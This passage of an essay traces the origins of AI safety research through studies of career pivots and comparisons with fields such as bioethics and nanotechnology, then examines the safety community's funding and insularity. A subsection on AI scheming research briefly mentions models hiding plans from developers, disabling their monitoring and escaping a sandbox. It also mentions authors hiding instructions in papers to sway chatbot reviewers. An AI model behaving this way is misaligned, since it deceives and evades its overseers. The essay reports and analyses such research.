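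A star's colleagues may have kept newcomers out after the star died. Growth was weaker in subfields where researchers worked on closely related problems or often coauthored papers, and where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or held much of the grant money. Several of these differences could be due to chance, and the subfields may have differed in other ways. Still, the differences fit plain discouragement better than Gieryn's idea of boundary work, since insiders don't need to call outsiders unscientific if the outsiders never apply.

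The newcomers' total output stayed the same, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The study therefore doesn't show that science as a whole gained. Azoulay and colleagues add that a leader who controls entry may help a young field build on shared methods, and that the prospect of such influence may encourage scientists to take risks. They decline to recommend any policy.

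### Why some outsiders succeed anyway

Hill and colleagues found that papers usually have less impact when their authors move far from their earlier research, while Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders write many highly cited papers in a field after one of its star scientists dies. These results are compatible, partly because outsiders can write more highly cited papers even if the average impact of their papers is not high.

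Suppose non-collaborators write 1,000 papers in a group of subfields and 30 of them are hits, meaning they rank in the top 5% of papers. After the stars die, the number of papers rises by 8.6% to 1,086, and the number of hits rises by about 28%, roughly what the study implies, to 38. The hit rate rises from 3.0% to 3.5%, which is still below the 5% average for all papers. The starting figure of 30 is invented, since Azoulay and colleagues didn't compare newcomers' papers with what the same people wrote in their old subfields. Their results would look the same whether or not the newcomers had faced a pivot penalty.

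The moves in the two studies also differ greatly in distance. A subfield in the star study had only about 76 papers on average when the star died. A biologist could enter one from another part of biology and keep citing mostly the same journals, which would count as a small move on the pivot measure. The most distant papers in Hill and colleagues' data come from people who cited almost nothing from their familiar literature. A scientist may do very well by bringing a useful technique to a neighbouring problem, but may not by starting again in another discipline.

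Selection is another part of the explanation. The pivot data include everyone who moved, for good reasons or bad, whereas after a star's death scientists could wait for an opportunity and enter only if they had something to offer. But selection can't be the whole explanation. If a star's presence had made entry equally harder for everyone, those who entered only after the death should have had weaker ideas, because anyone with a very good idea would have entered already. The extra papers were better than that, so stars had probably deterred ambitious work more than routine work. Readers may also have become more willing to cite new approaches once the star was no longer there to defend the old one.

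So the timing of a pivot matters as well as its distance. On the raw figures, a new topic would have to multiply the chance of a hit by 3.4 to offset the penalty for the largest pivots. Few topics could do that in an ordinary year, but early in the pandemic, or just after a subfield had opened up, the reward might have been large enough for a well-prepared newcomer. AI safety offered no such reward in 2000, because it had no ready audience among mainstream researchers. After 2015 it had grants and a growing audience, so people who entered then had much better prospects than anyone who had considered it fifteen years earlier.

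### How much of this applies to AI

None of these three studies examines AI research separately, and AI differs from biomedicine in important ways. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where people mostly work alone or where research needs very expensive equipment. Both warnings apply to AI, because one person could study Good's question alone in 2000, and leading models are now very expensive to train.

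Measuring distance by cited journals is also awkward for AI. A specialist in image recognition who started working on reward hacking could keep citing papers from NeurIPS and ICML, so the pivot might look small. If the same person had taken up Bostrom's arguments and begun citing philosophers, the pivot would seem very large. This suggests another reason why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" succeeded with machine-learning researchers where *Superintelligence* had not. It let them work on safety without giving up the literature they knew, which made the pivot smaller.

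*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning. Those who stuck to their earlier topics tended to publish more, but after 2013 their work also tended to have less impact, and this disadvantage grew gradually over the decade.

So switching to AI safety probably became easier at about the time mainstream AI researchers began to join the field. Researchers who had to learn new methods anyway gave up less by also changing problems. Most of them chose other applications of deep learning, so the upheaval can explain why researchers were free to move, but not why some moved to safety.

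The star study is harder to apply to the founding of AI safety. No eminent scientist dominated research on controlling advanced machines in 2000, because there was hardly any such research. If fear of competing with a star were the main thing keeping people out of a subject, a subject without one should have attracted them. The study is more relevant to what happens once a field has recognised leaders. Like the entrants in Azoulay and colleagues' data, the machine-learning researchers who came to AI safety after 2015 brought methods from elsewhere to questions that a small, close group had been discussing for years. But their entry did not depend on a leader's death, and more money and better AI systems were becoming available at the same time.

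These studies also don't directly explain the founders. Yudkowsky had no earlier field to leave. The pivot measure compares a new paper with its author's earlier ones, so it would be undefined for him in 2000, when he had no academic papers. Bostrom could write about AI without leaving philosophy. The evidence can explain why so few researchers who had something to lose by changing direction joined them.

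It can also give a rough idea of how much difference this made. Suppose that insiders and outsiders would have been equally likely to start the field if there were no penalty for changing direction, and that the penalty divided insiders' willingness by 3.4, the factor by which hits fell in the raw data. Outsiders would then have come first about 77% of the time, so AI safety would have been likely, but not certain, to begin outside mainstream AI research. Both assumptions are guesses, and for professors with permanent posts the factor is surely too large.

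## Histories of other new fields

The histories of other fields offer a rough check on that estimate. The origins of AI safety need little explanation if outsiders have founded most new fields, but if established researchers usually do it, something about AI must have been different. These histories also give some idea of whether starting outside the mainstream helps or harms a field later.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) compared several fields for Open Philanthropy, which was then working out how to fund research on AI risk. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety as it looked in 2016 and partly because useful histories of them existed. He read or skimmed more than fifty books. He gave most of his attention to bioethics and warned that his impressions of the other fields were even more likely to be wrong.

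His main conclusion is that the obvious ways to build up a young field, such as paying for fellowships, conferences and professorships, often work. This applies to fields that already exist, so his individual cases are more useful for understanding how fields start.

### Medical ethics without the doctors

Until the 1960s, doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics in the United States, and they mostly took it to mean competently doing what was best for the patient. Then heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that the profession generally saw as a distraction from medicine. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full-time and called themselves bioethicists. By the time courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had become the experts.

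Muehlhauser relies most on the historian Robert Baker, who shows how little ethics the medical schools had taught. In 1972 a survey asked 102 American schools about medical ethics. Of the 94 that replied, none required a course in it, and 15 taught nothing about it. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course. Nobody had needed a textbook before, so the schools adopted one that bioethicists had written, and new doctors learned ethics in the bioethicists' terms.

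Baker argues that new technology and scandals can't explain why bioethics arose in America, because Europe had them too. He thinks the difference was the American Medical Association, which from 1903 until the 1970s left every doctor to interpret its ethical principles for themselves. European medical societies kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated euthanasia practices with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly reserved scarce kidney dialysis for younger patients.

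This contrast is better evidence than the American story alone because it includes cases where the profession left no gap. But it compares only a few countries, which differ in many other ways. The American gap lasted about sixty years before anyone filled it, so neglect alone was not enough to produce bioethics, which also needed judges and officials who wanted answers. AI researchers left a similar gap in 2000, but no court or commission was asking how to control a machine more capable than people.

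Many of the bioethicists, like Bostrom but unlike Yudkowsky, were scholars with standing in another discipline. Doctors also helped found the two leading institutes. Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, started the Hastings Center in 1969 with the philosopher Daniel Callahan, and André Hellegers, an obstetrician, founded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics two years later. The medical profession as a whole neglected the subject, but a few of its members noticed this and brought in people from other fields to work on it.

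It was also cheap, with early funding that Muehlhauser puts at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on geriatrics, which already had journals and textbooks when the foundation began to concentrate on it. The sums come from different decades and were spent on different things, but the same amount of money may achieve much more in a subject that nobody else is working on.

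People disagree about whether doctors would have done better. Many doctors complained that bioethicists lacked medical knowledge and were too cautious about new treatments. But British doctors and officials denied dialysis to older patients with little public argument. Outsiders may be more willing to ask about a practice that suits a profession.

### Nanotechnology and cryonics

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to build objects with tiny machines that put reactive molecules exactly where they are needed. K. Eric Drexler presented it to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which promised an end to pollution and something close to immortality. The book also warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth. Drexler was then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, so AI researchers had another early warning, this time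 from someone who worked among them.

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperature after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Its founder, Robert Ettinger, was a physics teacher. By Muehlhauser's count, companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s.

Muehlhauser thinks both fields may have damaged themselves in the same way. Their advocates courted a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighboring fields, who might have joined them. Those scientists then excluded them. Specialists in the effects of cold on living tissue called cryonicists frauds, changed their societies' bylaws to bar them from membership, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser notes that this account comes from a cryonicist, so it may be one-sided.

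The claim about popular outreach fits Drexler only partly. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes letters in which Drexler cited a technical paper from 1981, five years before the popular book. He later earned an MIT doctorate and published a long technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). He had done a good deal of theory, but no experiments accompanied it.

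The claim about disparagement is easier to confirm. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a November 1998 conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded. In a lunchtime speech, Drexler cited his mentor Marvin Minsky's view that rudeness helps science progress, attacked his critics, and insisted that there was no real controversy because only his side was right. He also called the absence of cryonics from American health policy a "national disgrace".

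Yet scientists had not shut Drexler out at that point. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave the keynote at Drexler's conference, and more than 120 of the roughly 300 people attending came from universities or government laboratories. Many researchers came even though they preferred to ignore Drexler's ideas. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had attended two of the earlier conferences. He later told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology.

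Relations became much worse once the government was spending heavily on nanotechnology. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) announced the programme that January and proposed to raise federal spending on nanotechnology from $270 million to $497 million in a year. Muehlhauser writes that Drexler was largely left out of the programme. He wrongly says that President George W. Bush created it in 2003, and seems to have confused it with U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which became law that December.

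Mainstream nanoscience got its first large budget before Smalley and Drexler quarreled in public, so the quarrel can't have decided who received that money. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay about the dangers of nanotechnology and other new technologies. Smalley attacked Drexler's idea in *Scientific American* in September 2001, and the two exchanged their angriest letters in late 2003. According to Baum, Smalley believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field.

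Gieryn's account of boundary work predicts roughly this sequence. Scientists mostly tolerated or ignored Drexler while he was only a nuisance, and attacked him after his warnings became a possible threat to a large budget. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) accused the leaders of a "funding coalition" of redefining "nanotechnology" to exclude his version of it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Smalley's stated worry gives the accusation some support.

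### Outside money in elite law schools

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to study how laws affect behaviour. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. One of its founders, Aaron Director, came to Chicago with Volker Fund money that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged. The field's founders were newcomers to legal scholarship, but they worked at a leading university.

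Muehlhauser bases his account on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, which describes a field where newcomers could succeed very quickly. Douglas Baird, who became dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining why everybody in it was wrong. Baird said he got tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

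The pivot studies show that changing subject usually puts researchers at a disadvantage. In this case, though, an ordinary economic idea was unfamiliar to the new audience but easy for it to understand. AI safety had nothing comparable in 2000.

Henry Manne, a law professor who was good at raising money, ran courses in economics for law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began funding law and economics programmes at the most prestigious law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and between 1986 and 1989 the foundation also funded programmes at Stanford, Columbia, Berkeley and five others. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics from 1985 to 1989.

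DiMaggio and Powell would have expected this imitation. Open Philanthropy later did something similar for AI safety when it funded Russell's centre at Berkeley.

But a donor who copied Olin might not have the same success. Muehlhauser suspects that the wider free-market movement succeeded mainly because its policies benefited businesses and rich people, who could pay to promote it. Some backers of law and economics came from that movement. Preventing an AI disaster would benefit nearly everybody, so no particular group has the same reason to pay for it. American environmentalism grew without such backers, but it had a mass membership, which AI safety has never had.

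### Two fields that began inside

Most cases in Muehlhauser's survey are movements that wanted to change what a profession did. Two fields closer to ordinary science began differently.

Genetic toxicology studies whether chemicals damage genes. Scott Frickel wrote a history of how the field formed in the late 1960s, and his theory of intellectual movements grew partly out of this case. Geneticists had known for decades that radiation causes mutations, and some began to worry that drugs, pesticides and food additives did too. In 1969 Alexander Hollaender, who had long directed biology research at the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the founding of the Environmental Mutagen Society with colleagues including the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. Frickel treats these scientists as activists, though they were careful to present their society as a scientific body that did not campaign.

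This is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that AI safety had to begin outside mainstream AI research. Eminent insiders organised a field to prevent a harm that might not become visible for a generation, much as Frickel and Gross's theory predicts. They also soon had a good experiment, a test that Bruce Ames developed in the 1970s using bacteria that can't grow without a particular nutrient. A chemical that causes mutations lets some of the bacteria make the nutrient again, and they grow into colonies that a technician can count. A graduate student could test a new chemical in days.

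Geneticists had two advantages over AI researchers. They could use the methods they had developed for radiation, so few of them had to change direction much. And the suspect products belonged mainly to the chemical and drug industries, whereas an AI researcher who warned about advanced AI was warning about the goal of their own field. That doesn't always stop researchers, since biologists publicly warned about their own methods of altering genes before the 1975 Asilomar meeting. But those biologists already had the methods they were warning about, while AI researchers in 2000 did not yet have advanced AI.

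Wei Dai disputed Richard Ngo's view that outsiders usually start new fields, citing cryptography, the study of secret communication. For much of the twentieth century, governments did most of the research, and companies such as IBM and Bell Labs did some. Cryptography became a large academic field after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret while someone else listens to everything they send.

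In an example with small numbers, Alice and Bob publicly agree on 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 4, works out 5⁴ = 625, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, which is also 4. Bob secretly picks 3, divides 5³ = 125 by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 10. Alice then raises Bob's 10 to the power of 4, and Bob raises Alice's 4 to the power of 3. Both divide their results by 23 and get a remainder of 18, a number neither of them has sent. In 1976, nobody knew a practical way for the listener to work out the shared number when the numbers used were very large.

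Hellman was a professor, which supports Dai's view. Diffie had no doctorate and no regular academic post, and Ralph Merkle, who had a similar idea independently, was a student at Berkeley. Merkle's instructor did not like his project proposal, and a reviewer for a leading computing journal rejected his paper as outside the mainstream of cryptography. So cryptography also had outsiders who met some resistance, but Hellman, an established professor, worked with Diffie and took Merkle on as a doctoral student.

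Insiders had also discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography a few years earlier. They were mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept the work secret until 1997. They didn't found a field, because they couldn't publish their ideas or train students in them. Good and Wiener could publish, but they didn't train anyone to work on the control of machines either.

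### The cases side by side

| Field | Founders' standing | Reaction of the established field | Early money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Philosophers and theologians, with a few doctors | Neglect, then annoyance | Foundations and federal grants | Took over the teaching of medical ethics in the US |
| Molecular nanotechnology | An engineer with little standing in chemistry | Some interest, then hostility | Private donors | Stalled for decades, while other nanoscience grew |
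| Cryonics | A physics teacher and enthusiasts | Hostility | Private donors | Still marginal |
| Law and economics | Economists and lawyers at a leading university | Resistance, then imitation | Conservative foundations | Became part of mainstream legal scholarship |
| Genetic toxicology | Eminent geneticists | Mostly support | Government laboratories and agencies | Regulators adopted its tests |
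| Academic cryptography | A professor, a researcher without a doctorate and students | Scepticism, and unease in intelligence agencies | University posts and research grants | Became a large field within computer science |
| AI safety | A self-taught writer and an Oxford philosopher | Indifference, mockery, then growing acceptance | A few rich donors, later foundations and companies | Entered machine learning after 2015 |

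Outsiders sometimes found fields, but the table gives no reason to think this is normal. Apart from AI safety, only nanotechnology and cryonics were started mainly by people with little standing in the science they needed, and both stalled. The founders of the other four had secure positions in the field itself or a neighbouring one, and all four fields succeeded.

If the founders' standing made no difference, there would be a one in fifteen chance that the two fields out of six that stalled were also the two with outside founders. That figure overstates the evidence, because the two fields, nanotechnology and cryonics, were connected. Merkle, who had moved from cryptography to nanotechnology, was a director of the cryonics organisation Alcor, and Drexler was on its scientific advisory board. Many cryonicists also hoped that Drexler's machines would repair frozen tissue. If nanotechnology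 and cryonics count as one case, the chance rises to one in five.

These cases are also not a fair sample. Muehlhauser chose his partly for their likeness to AI risk, and this section includes the insider-led fields because they test his pattern. Fields that fail early also leave little for historians to find. Suppose that outsiders try to start 200 fields and ten succeed. If historians write about nine of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures, a reader will find nine successes and nine or ten failures, and may conclude that outsiders succeed about half the time, when the true rate is 5%. The same bias affects attempts by insiders, and nobody knows whether their failures are easier or harder to find.

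The cases suggest that a founder's distance from the field matters less than whether an established institution takes the founder in. Hellman brought Diffie and Merkle to Stanford, and Georgetown and the new institutes took in the bioethicists. Oxford took in Bostrom, but for most of AI safety's first fifteen years nobody within AI research did the same for the field's founders.

### Did hostility stop nanotechnology?

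Nanotechnology is the closest parallel to early AI safety. In both cases, a small, privately funded group made a theoretical argument about a powerful future technology, warned that it could be catastrophic, and irritated the scientists who knew most about the subject. If scientists' hostility stopped nanotechnology, it could easily have stopped AI safety too. But if nanotechnology failed because its claims were weak, the AI researchers who ignored Yudkowsky in 2000 were following a sensible rule.

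Smalley objected that a machine can't assemble things atom by atom because the "fingers" holding each atom would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that the enzymes we know need water, which rules out making steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his factories would use mechanical control instead of enzymes. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that probably very few reactions would work reliably.

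Neither could settle this by argument, because the answer depended on an error rate that nobody had measured. Suppose that each step in building an object goes wrong with probability *e*, and the machine can't correct mistakes. An object that takes *n* steps then comes out perfect with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a million, an object that takes a million steps is perfect 37% of the time, and one that takes ten million steps is perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler calculated that errors would be extremely rare and planned for spare parts to cover the rest. A chemist who thought *e* was much larger would expect most of the factory's products to be defective.

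Congress had asked for a review of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The committee decided to consider Drexler's broader idea as well. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that his arguments used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict what the systems he proposed would achieve, because many of the key ideas had not been tested experimentally. It placed the work outside mainstream science and engineering and compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket. It also recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

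Nine years later, Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found no scientific consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most of its interviewees thought some version was feasible in principle. It also noted that a dismissive Royal Society report discussed the idea on only two pages.

The case that weak evidence held the field back is fairly strong. Drexler was asking chemists to believe in machines that nobody knew how to begin building. In 1998 he joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one, so hostile reviewers can't explain his lack of grants up to then. The government didn't insist on quick results either. The White House said in 2000 that many of the initiative's goals might take twenty years or more.

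Weak evidence is a poor explanation for what happened after 2006, though. A committee had declined to endorse Drexler's predictions but still recommended experiments. According to an opinion piece in The New Atlantis, the government funded none of them while spending billions on other nanotechnology. Perhaps nobody submitted a good proposal, but after Smalley's attacks, a young chemist would have had reason to worry about what colleagues would think of submitting one.

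The first results came from a company, CBN Nano Technologies, which for years had filed patent applications instead of publishing journal articles. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), an announcement by a member of the team, describes molecules the researchers designed that sit on a silicon surface and can transfer a single carbon atom with its two hydrogens. Later experiments placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites and joined them into short chains. Merkle co-authored three of the main papers, according to *Mechanosynthesis*, which also stresses that nobody has built an assembler. The results are compatible with Smalley's guess that few reactions would work, but they show that the idea could be tested. The tests came almost twenty years after the committee had called for them.

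Merkle had an unwelcome idea in cryptography as a student, and he overcame rejection within a few years because anybody who doubted him could check the mathematics. He waited decades with an unwelcome idea in nanotechnology, even though he was by then an established computer scientist. Since his standing had risen, the longer wait was probably due to the difficulty of testing the idea.

It seems most likely that lack of evidence kept nanotechnology small and that hostility delayed the evidence. AI safety had the same problem in 2000. The 2009 AAAI panel responded much as the nanotechnology committee did, with doubts and a call for research that had little effect.

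AI safety avoided the same fate largely because of other people's work. Drexler's supporters had to build the first crude versions of their machines themselves before anyone could test their claims. Deep learning, by contrast, was developed by universities and companies for their own reasons, and their systems gave "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" its subject matter. If progress in neural networks had stalled in 2012, AI safety might now look much like molecular nanotechnology, with the same arguments and donors it had then.

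A sceptic in 2000 could therefore reasonably have expected AI safety to follow the same course as nanotechnology. The comparison would have been a less reliable guide to whether the danger was real, because the field's growth depended on how soon anyone could test its claims, and a claim can be true long before anyone can test it.

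## Observation of the separate safety community

By the time deep learning gave AI safety researchers something to test, the field had its own ways to recruit, train and pay people and to publish their work, mostly outside universities. These allowed people to keep working on the founders' question while mainstream researchers ignored it. They may also have produced a second research community that is hard to redirect.

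### A study that began with the money

In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed recalls that as a graduate student at Berkeley she kept meeting people at AI events who seemed closely connected to each other but not quite mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding AI safety through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed, by then at Princeton, and four colleagues set out to study how the community spread its ideas. Bankman-Fried's company soon went bankrupt and the fund closed, but the community kept growing.

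Ahmed and colleagues published "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the journal First Monday. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They identify four activities that sustain this community and reinforce each other: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

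Online community-building includes web forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forum debates and goes to work on language models at a company. In their spare time, the student reads papers from the same forums about making such models safer. Forecasts of advanced AI give a person like this a reason to hurry, and research papers give them something to work on. Prizes let a donor choose a question and invite people it has never met to work on it.

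Ahmed says in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the researchers started with the Future Fund's grants and the career site 80,000 Hours. She also mentions interviews about what alignment researchers do day to day, but Princeton CITP, where she worked, lists those as a separate project. The journal paper therefore seems to rest mainly on what the community published and funded, which is better evidence of how a community presents itself than of how much its members disagree. Starting with one donor's grants also tends to make a community look more unified than it is. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the fund's recipients were computer science professors who used the money to get out of teaching for a term and saw it as just another grant.

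*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), by contrast, reports more disagreement with the field's standard views than expected. It is based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer had asked them not to defer to others' opinions, which would bring out disagreement. The two studies are compatible if members of the community agree about which question matters but disagree about the answer, as people in most fields do.

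### Entering, publishing and getting paid

Much of the community's discussion takes place on LessWrong, where researchers can post work and get detailed replies quickly. The Alignment Forum, an offshoot, is more selective. According to Transformer, authors must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A professor with many conference papers would therefore still have to earn that trust.

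Training programmes partly fill the role of a graduate school. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people early in their careers with mentors. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years and that MATS was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Graduates can seek jobs at non-profit laboratories such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, or at METR, which tests the frontier companies' models. Several of METR's researchers came from those companies.

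Most of this depends on donors close to effective altruism. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Between January 2024 and the renaming, it gave more than $205 million to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Its smaller grants alone could support someone from student to professional without that person ever applying to a university. It recommended $77,000 for six-month scholarships in Buenos Aires, about $219,000 partly for a research mentorship programme in Oxford, and $1.7 million over three years for a shared office in Berkeley.

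Many of these details come from Transformer's article on the community's insularity, and Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. The article criticises a system that Coefficient funds, so it doesn't seem biased in Coefficient's favour. Still, it would be better to have a similar investigation by journalists with no connection to the field.

The dependence on one donor seems to be easing. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of grants and publications, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others funded national institutes. It also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, whose investors expect a return. Governments may want something different for their money. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that people can cooperate under the term "AI safety" without agreeing on what it means, and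 that officials have used it for everything from civil rights to competition with China.

Researchers also don't simply study what donors pay for. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But companies do much of this research with their own money, so the low grant total doesn't show that interpretability researchers are independent of their funders.

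### Speed, freedom and blind spots

The separate system's main advantage is probably that people can stay in it. Myers found that biologists who won targeted grants drifted back toward their old topics within four to five years. A MATS graduate has less reason to drift, because other organisations will pay for the same kind of work. The forums also gave people somewhere to discuss a question that conferences had no good way to judge.

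People in the community more often mention speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". But mainstream researchers handle the same problem by posting papers online before review. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that by the time a conference takes place, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter. Speed is therefore a poor reason never to submit a paper for review, since researchers can reasonably post it without waiting for the referees.

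Academic review in machine learning is also worse than its reputation. Reviewing is unpaid and slow, and enough referees have used ChatGPT to write their reviews that ICML added a statement condemning the practice. ICML also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a chatbot. A forum thread with a dozen interested readers may well catch more mistakes than two tired referees. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post by a member of the effective altruism community, nevertheless defends peer review. It points out that many communities have tried to design the best institution for finding the truth collectively, and that nearly every academic discipline ended up with peer review.

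The number of readers matters less if they all think alike. Suppose each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a given mistake. The chance that five independent readers all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But suppose 40% of mistakes follow from an assumption that everybody on the forum shares, so nobody there can see them. Five readers will then miss about half of all mistakes (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.17), and fifty will still miss 40%. An outsider who doesn't share the assumption could catch some of the mistakes that follow from it.

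Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, shows the problems a lack of outside contact can cause. Researchers in language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers trained by the safety community don't engage with mainstream conferences and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. Specialists often make this complaint about newcomers, and reinvention is more wasteful than dangerous. But a reviewer from language processing could have told the newcomers about the older work.

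Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that some academics had taken up the subject too, since students need advisers and funders need people to fund. By late 2025, Google DeepMind was cutting back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. A popular topic can attract too many people in any field, but the risk is greater in AI safety because funders and researchers often know each other and sometimes live together.

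The collapse of the Future Fund also showed the limits of the community's forecasting. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone associated with the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself. Bankman-Fried's fraud also fooled professional investors, so this isn't strong evidence that the community was unusually bad at seeing risks. But the community had let a good part of its field depend on one man's fortune, even though it specialised in foreseeing disasters.

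### Chimpanzees and scheming

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming if it secretly pursues goals that its makers don't want. One of the apes was Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom Herbert Terrace's team at Columbia University taught to use signs. Terrace at first thought Nim was making sentences, but when he studied the video recordings, he found that the teachers had often prompted the signs without realising it.

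Summerfield and colleagues worry that safety researchers could make a similar mistake. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they say that most of these researchers are motivated by genuine concern about powerful AI, and may therefore be prone to see "rogue" behaviour where there is none. They add that a small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers. The journalist Sigal Samuel reported that Summerfield's group was asking for more rigour because it takes the risks seriously.

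The comparison seems fair for claims about what an AI system wants. A model that writes "I must hide this from my developers" may be carrying out a plan or continuing a story that the experimenters began, and researchers who expect a plan will tend to see one. The comparison works less well for claims about what a system can do. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology conference paper, lists "existence proofs" among the ways safety experiments make speculative risks tangible. A single well-documented case proves that a behaviour is possible, though not that it is common.

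Two other differences favour the AI researchers. A model that disables its own monitoring is dangerous whatever is going on inside it, whereas whether Nim had language depended on what was going on in his mind. Experiments on models are also much easier to repeat than raising a chimpanzee for years, if outsiders can get access to the same model. Some evidence now comes from outside these staged experiments, such as the escape of an OpenAI model from its sandbox, though Summerfield and colleagues' caution about motives applies to it too.

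### Why safety researchers stayed away

By 2023, safety researchers were keeping their distance from academic machine learning partly by choice. That year David Krueger posted on LessWrong the three reasons safety researchers outside academia tended to give him for not publishing at the usual conferences. According to Transformer, they said that the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

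None of these reasons is that conferences would reject the work, so boundary work by the mainstream can't be the whole explanation for the separation in 2023. Some people may say they are busy when they actually expect to be rejected, though. Azoulay and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology, where outsiders seemed to be absent from a star's subfield mostly because they hadn't tried to enter it. But not knowing how to write a machine-learning paper is partly a result of having trained outside the field, so a community that trains its own recruits can stay separate without anyone intending it.

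Krueger thought this hurt the community's reputation. LessWrong also carries posts on subjects such as transhumanism, and some claims about AI that regularly appear there are poorly supported. Krueger wrote that established academics who see these posts may conclude that its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure. Academics who judged the field by its forum would then have missed the better work that might have corrected their impression.

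The charge of insularity fits the safety community's older forum culture better than the much larger field of 2026. After the article on insularity, Transformer printed replies from readers who pointed out that most MATS scholars publish at the main conferences and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* also found individual researchers with mixed credentials who connect universities with companies. Krueger was describing people outside academia in 2023, and many of those who joined later came from machine learning and kept its habits.

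In one of the printed replies, a lawyer warned that people who constantly hear that their research matters may lose the ability to judge whether it does. The lawyer also said that accounts of how safety work makes a difference often follow a particular funder's logic, such as wanting a certain number of people to move into AI safety full-time. Someone who measures success by the number of recruits will find it hard to notice if the recruits are working on the wrong thing.

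### Is the new field now hard to redirect?

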